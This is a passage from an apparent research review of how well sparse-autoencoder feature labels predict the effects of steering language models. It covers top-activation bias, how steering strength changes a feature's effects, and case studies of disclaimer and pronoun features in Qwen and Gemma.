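Edits with the two newer SAE designs tested were about as good as those with the reference dictionary, especially when labels were ignored. Edits with an older design were markedly worse. Labels that fit a feature's whole range of activations can therefore be a useful guide to its effect, but the feature with the best label isn't always the best one to edit.

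This is a favourable setting for labels. The best SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type, and SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse. The edits also used activation strengths that the features had in real sentences. Amplifying a feature far beyond its natural range, in open-ended writing, could easily have less predictable effects.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only how a label's examples are sampled and then measures whether steering becomes less surprising. That experiment would directly test how much of the mismatch between labels and steering effects comes from top-activation bias.

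Some studies came close to testing whether labels written from a wider range of activations predict steering effects better. Paulo and colleagues wrote labels from top, random and evenly spread examples and had a way to score steering effects, but they compared the three kinds of label only on how well they predict when a feature fires. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent can sample from the whole activation range, but it can also steer the model and look up which tokens a feature promotes, so if its labels predicted steering better, wider sampling might not be the reason.

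Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking a random set of features and having the same explainer write two labels for each, one from 40 top examples and one from 40 examples spread evenly over the activation deciles. They would steer with each feature once, so that both labels are judged on the same texts, and use the three-way test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues to see which label predicts the effect more often. A third label, written from the output, would show how much improvement is realistically possible.

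The sample would need to be large. Suppose that wider sampling raised the success rate by 3 points, and that the judge was right about one label and wrong about the other for 30% of features. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about

$$n \approx 0.3 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}600$$

features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 4,160 in Gemma alone, so this is affordable.

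The average could still hide changes in individual labels, as it did when EleutherAI compared sampling methods. Wider sampling improved the "buffer" label but ruined the food label, and two such changes would cancel out. The researchers should therefore also report results separately for features whose new label covers more of their activations. If top-activation bias causes much of the mismatch, the steering effects of those features should become easier to predict. If the effects stay just as surprising, the labels' narrowness wasn't the main problem, and the next step would be to measure everything else that steering changes in the text.

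## Whether a feature's effect changes with steering strength

Steering a feature can change the text in different ways at different strengths. Many checks of a label use only one steering strength, often several times beyond the feature's natural range. If the effect changes as the strength grows, such a check may test the label against behaviour that ordinary text never produces.

### Anthropic's first demonstrations

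Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation. They also clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge", as quoted by Ronge and colleagues.

The researchers steered on prompts that didn't activate either feature, and they considered the match between labels and effects compelling evidence that the labels describe how the model uses the features. The match is good evidence that each feature promotes something close to its label. But they report only one steering strength for each feature, and a single mention of a bridge can't show whether the transit feature also promotes trains and tunnels.

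*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fires on errors in computer code but not on typos in English prose. Clamping it to a large positive value made the model predict an error message for code that had no bug. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict what buggy code would have printed without the bug. The encoder never produces negative strengths, so the second result shows that steering well outside the natural range can still have the effect one would expect from the label.

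Templeton and colleagues suspect that steering needs high strengths because it changes one feature, while ordinary text activates several related ones together. Suppose five features with perpendicular decoder directions all fire at strength 8 on text about a topic, and each has an overlap of 0.4 with the direction that makes the model write about that topic. Together they contribute 5 × 8 × 0.4 = 16. Getting 16 from one feature requires raising it to 40, five times its natural strength.

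Any side effect of that feature also becomes five times as large. If its decoder direction has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for formal tone, steering adds 0.8 to formality at strength 8, which a reader may not notice, and 4 at strength 40. Strong steering can therefore reveal an overlap that hardly matters in ordinary text.

### Side effects within the usable range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of the same model, most of them related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's accuracy on general-knowledge and medical questions, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are multiples of the feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier work, most of the range from −5 to 5 is still outside what occurs naturally, which is only 0 to 1.

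Unexpected effects also appeared within the usable range. Raising the steering strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% but its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration itself raised it by only 3.9%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects, since its accuracy held up at these strengths.

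The model may connect the two topics itself, so this effect doesn't necessarily show that the feature is impure. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the researchers used prompts instead of steering. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when told that it generally opposed them. More support didn't always mean fewer such answers, since a prompt expressing strong support for abortion rights gave 41%. Still, a feature that directly changed only the model's stance on abortion might also change its answers on immigration, as the prompts did.

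The appendix also shows one feature's effect at three strengths. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave several endings that used both "he" and "she". With the gender bias feature at 5, it called the nurse "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary school teaching instead of completing the sentence. The subject was still gender at work, as the label would suggest.

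### Why an effect can rise and then fall

A direction with one consistent effect can show that effect at one steering strength and not at a higher one. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved this for a simplified language model. An effect that disappears at higher strength is therefore not enough to show that the feature does two different things.

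In that model, steering at strength α adds αm to a word's score, where m is a fixed number for each word z. The word's probability is then

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_y p_y(0)\,e^{\alpha m_y}}$$

and it changes with strength according to

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_z(\alpha) = m_z - \sum_y p_y(\alpha)\, m_y$$

The sum is the average m of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. It grows with α, because steering moves probability towards words with a high m. A word's probability rises while its m is above this average and falls once the average exceeds it. Every word's probability therefore peaks at some strength, except for the words with the highest or lowest m.

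Take an invented tennis feature, with m equal to 2 for "tennis", 1 for "soccer" and 0 for "baseball":

| Steering strength | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

Someone who tried only strength 2 would usually see soccer and might conclude that the label was wrong or the feature impure. Ronge and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered a real tennis feature, which produced soccer and basketball at a coefficient of 1 and tennis only at 2.

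The proof treats each concept as a separate set of words, and it covers steering vectors made from differences between average activations, not SAE features. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found support for its predictions in experiments on eleven language models.

Very strong steering has a further effect. Models rescale their activation vectors, and as α grows, the rescaled vector approaches the decoder direction itself:

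$$\frac{\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}\|} \to \mathbf{d}$$

At high strengths, the prompt hardly matters, and later layers receive nearly the same vector at every token. This would explain why Claude 3 Sonnet could repeat one token indefinitely when steered at around 100 times a feature's maximum activation. A better SAE doesn't seem to remove the problem. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which introduces a new SAE method, reports that high strengths disrupted the model with every method tested, including its own.

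### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen followed individual features across a range of steering strengths. Their main example comes from Qwen3 1.7B, a small model made by Alibaba, and an SAE from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public set of SAEs for Qwen models. They gave one feature the working label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples often opened with the model saying it had no personal thoughts or emotions.

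The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five steering strengths. Strength here is the length of the vector they added at every token.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers with philosophical vocabulary | 8.3% | 56.2% | 88.5% | 61.5% | 1.0% |
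| Answers that failed the usual checks for broken text | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Lexically intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer, which shouldn't happen if the feature simply promotes them. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

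Most of these answers were repetitive, though. An answer counted as lexically intact if it repeated no five-word phrase and its number of different words was at least 60% of its length. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed, compared with 89 without steering. The usual checks for loops and odd lengths missed this repetition completely.

The case also fails the rule the researchers set, before running a larger test, for when a feature switches from one behaviour to another. The rule requires a steering strength at which the share of answers containing nouns typical of the feature's top examples is at least 30 percentage points below its peak. At that strength, fewer than 10% of answers can be broken, and the text must be less than twice as surprising to the unsteered model as its normal output.

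In the larger test, which used other prompts, the typical nouns became more common at a steering strength of +500, appearing in 97.9% of answers. The text was also 6.8 times as surprising as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think the surprise condition works backwards, because a new voice is always unexpected while repeated phrases are easy to predict. They are probably right, but they reached this view after seeing the results.

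The 97.9% figure also makes the effect less mysterious. On those prompts, amplifying the feature produced more of the nouns typical of its top examples. But on the eight questions about the model itself, it made both the disclaimers and the philosophical vocabulary rarer.

### From "I" to "we"

The researchers found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B, with a feature whose label was about AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. They steered it on three open-ended prompts, with 36 answers at each strength, and counted how often the model spoke mainly as "we" in its opening sentences.

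| Steering strength | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| Mainly "we" | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a steering strength of −200, every answer used "we", and 88.9% were lexically intact. Word variety was 98% of normal, so broken writing doesn't explain the change to "we".

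At −200, all 36 answers used "we" and 22 of them (61.1%) still contained a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer. From −200 to +200, the range where the writing is good, disclaimers became more common or stayed level while "we" became less common, so neither rose and then fell. One would expect this from a single direction with opposite effects at its two ends.

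Even so, the label left out the feature's effect on the choice of pronoun, which may be larger than its effect on disclaimers. Changing the steering strength from 0 to −100 multiplied the odds of "we" by about 105 and divided the odds of a disclaimer by 10. These figures depend on a handful of answers, since only two unsteered answers used "we" and only one lacked a disclaimer. But the effect on pronouns seems to be at least as large as the effect on disclaimers.

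### Two comparison features and a search through fifty

The researchers steered two more Qwen features for comparison, one labelled as humans creating art and the other as metaphysical questions. They measured philosophical vocabulary for both:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art feature | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysics feature | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

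At +1000, 88.9% of the answers steered with the metaphysics feature were broken text, so the feature seems to lose its effect because there was little vocabulary of any kind left to count. A rise and fall in the measured effect is therefore hard to interpret without reading the output.

The researchers give the art feature as their example of a steady response. Its label is about art, but they measured its effect on philosophical words, so the numbers don't show whether it promotes art steadily. Its steered text was also judged to be broken in a later check.

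They then applied their rule to 50 Qwen features, including these three, using 12,000 new answers. Only one feature met the rule, and its output was strings of single words separated by commas. With a stricter check for broken text, no feature met the rule.

A second search ranked outputs by how much their nouns had changed from normal. Language models judged the ten most changed outputs that had passed the stricter check, and found all ten broken. The disclaimer feature's output at +500 had ranked second, so it should have been one of the ten, unless the researchers left it out as a known case.

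This doesn't mean that changes of behaviour are rare. Wherever amplification was strong enough to change Qwen's style, the variety of words had already dropped to less than half of normal, so there was almost no well-written text in which to find a new behaviour. The searches also covered only the strengths −1000, −500, 0, +500 and +1000, and could have missed changes at strengths in between. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give no estimate of how common such changes are.

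The problem doesn't affect every model equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying one feature added its typical vocabulary to 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, car engines and flat tyres, depending on the question. Most of this text was lexically intact, with a slightly more varied vocabulary than normal. The added vector was about 29% as long as the model's typical activation vector, close to the 32% for Qwen at +500. We therefore can't predict from the added vector's relative length whether the text will stay intact.

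### Random directions of the same size

In the study's random-direction control, the main result was that suppressing three Qwen features together produced placeholder text far more often than steering along random directions did. This result depends on matching the size of the two interventions.

Adding three vectors at strength 500 isn't the same as adding one. If the three decoder directions have length one, their sum has length

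$$\|\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3\| = \sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

where the numbers in brackets are the overlaps between pairs. The combined push is therefore about 955, and the researchers compared it with random pushes of 1000. On the recipe question alone, 4 of 12 answers contained placeholders, against 2 of 400 with random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features, each chosen to give the same total push, produced none in 360 answers.

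Similarly, in Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of answers to practical questions, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama, suppressing three features at strength 10 broke 20.8% of such answers, while suppressing only one of them at that strength broke none. But when the push on that one feature was made as large as the combined push, it broke 12.5%, and the samples are too small to distinguish this from 20.8%. Much of the apparent difference between steering with one feature and with three may therefore come from the size of the push.

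These experiments counted placeholders and broken text, not disclaimers, so they don't directly test whether the disclaimer feature's change of voice was general disruption. An indirect comparison suggests it wasn't. Steering in random directions at strength 1000 left word variety at 65% of normal, while steering with the disclaimer feature at 500 reduced it to 46%. The two tests used different questions, but the repetition seems to come from the disclaimer feature's direction. The feature may be promoting a small set of contemplative words so strongly that they displace most others.

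### How natural is a strength of 500?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't report how strongly the disclaimer feature fires without steering, but they did compare each feature's average activation in introspective answers that used philosophical vocabulary with its average in practical answers about things like recipes and car repairs. The largest difference for any feature was 31.55, so steering the disclaimer feature at +500 adds at least about 16 times as much per token as its natural difference between the two groups.

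The feature's strongest single activations could be much higher than its average. If it fired at strength 300 on one token in ten and was inactive on the rest, its average would be 30. A steering strength of 500 might then be less than twice a natural activation. But steering applies that strength at every token, including those in the question, while natural text in this example would activate the feature on only one token in ten.

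The model's rescaling also weakens everything else in the vector. Activation vectors in Qwen's answers have an average length of about 840. If the steering direction is perpendicular to such a vector, then after rescaling, the original content keeps this share of its size:

$$\frac{840}{\sqrt{840^2 + 500^2}} \approx 0.86$$

At +1000, the share is 0.64, so part of the change at high strengths comes from weakening whatever the model was already representing, regardless of the steering direction.

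### Effects at natural strength

Hoang and colleagues avoided unnatural strengths by deleting features instead of amplifying them. Deletion removes only what the feature was already contributing. Their method, called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, does this in up to 64 contexts for each feature and records how the scores of all possible next tokens change. It scales each set of changes to length one, giving a direction **v**, and then averages the similarity between every pair of contexts:

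$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

Here n is the number of contexts. C is 1 if deletion changes the scores in the same proportions in every context. A low C is harder to interpret, because the effects can still lie along a single line. For example, C is −1/3 if deletion has one effect in two contexts and exactly the opposite effect in two others. The method therefore also checks for a shared line, a few separate directions, and a small number of dimensions that contain nearly all of the variation.

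Very few of the 10,632 features tied to facts about cities had effects in one consistent direction. Another 14 had effects along a shared line but with opposite signs in different contexts, so amplifying one by the same amount could make a word more likely in one prompt and less likely in another. Twelve had several separate directions. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the features had effects that varied mainly within a few dimensions, and most of the rest had no pattern that the method could identify.

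Excessive strength therefore can't be the only reason that a feature's effects vary. But varied effects don't show that a feature is impure. Hoang and colleagues point out that several separate directions may reflect different prompt templates or token positions. The study also measures only the next token in one small model, so it can't show whether the voice would change in a longer steered answer.

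### Impure, mislabelled or pushed too hard?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled the disclaimer feature again to see whether steering would lead to a different label. They gave its four strongest examples to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, in two runs, without saying where the texts came from. Both labels were about introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of the examples opened with one.

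This is the best evidence that the label was the main problem. Someone who expects a feature about introspection to produce introspective writing wouldn't find the contemplative voice very surprising. The same four examples were enough to find the better label without steering.

The researchers then gave the labelling model 12 answers steered at +500. Both runs returned the same label, "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think only steering could reveal the part about "any topic". But the steered answers included recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, while the four original examples all came from introspective questions, so the labelling model had no evidence about other topics when it produced the original labels. The feature's weaker activations on a broad sample of ordinary text might have shown the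 same thing, but the researchers didn't use such a sample.

A poor label and excessive steering strength therefore seem enough to explain the Qwen feature's surprising effect. The feature was labeled as being about disclaimers when it was probably about introspection, and steering too strongly turned most of the introspective writing into repetition. The feature could still be impure, but impurity isn't needed to explain these results.

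The Gemma feature is harder to judge. The steered text was well written, so excessive strength is a poor explanation, and the label missed the effect on pronouns. That effect and the disclaimers could be unrelated and happen to share a direction, or both could come from one broader function, such as setting the AI apart from its human readers. A model that stopped doing this might say "we" and give fewer disclaimers. If there is one broader function, suppressing the feature should have other effects that nobody has checked yet, such as making the model describe meals or childhood memories as if it shared them. If only the pronouns and disclaimers changed, the feature would look more like a mixture of unrelated effects.

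Steering at much lower strengths would help explain the effects of both features. At small strengths, each effect grows in proportion to the strength, so if one direction promotes two things in the same context, both should appear from the start and in a fixed ratio. An effect that begins only well above the feature's natural maximum would have to come from later thresholds, competition between words or disruption. For the Qwen disclaimer feature, the lowest positive strength tested was 500. A useful test would steer at several strengths between zero and the natural maximum, with random directions of equal size for comparison. It should also measure the models' word probabilities directly, because a small change may not alter any of the 96 answers.
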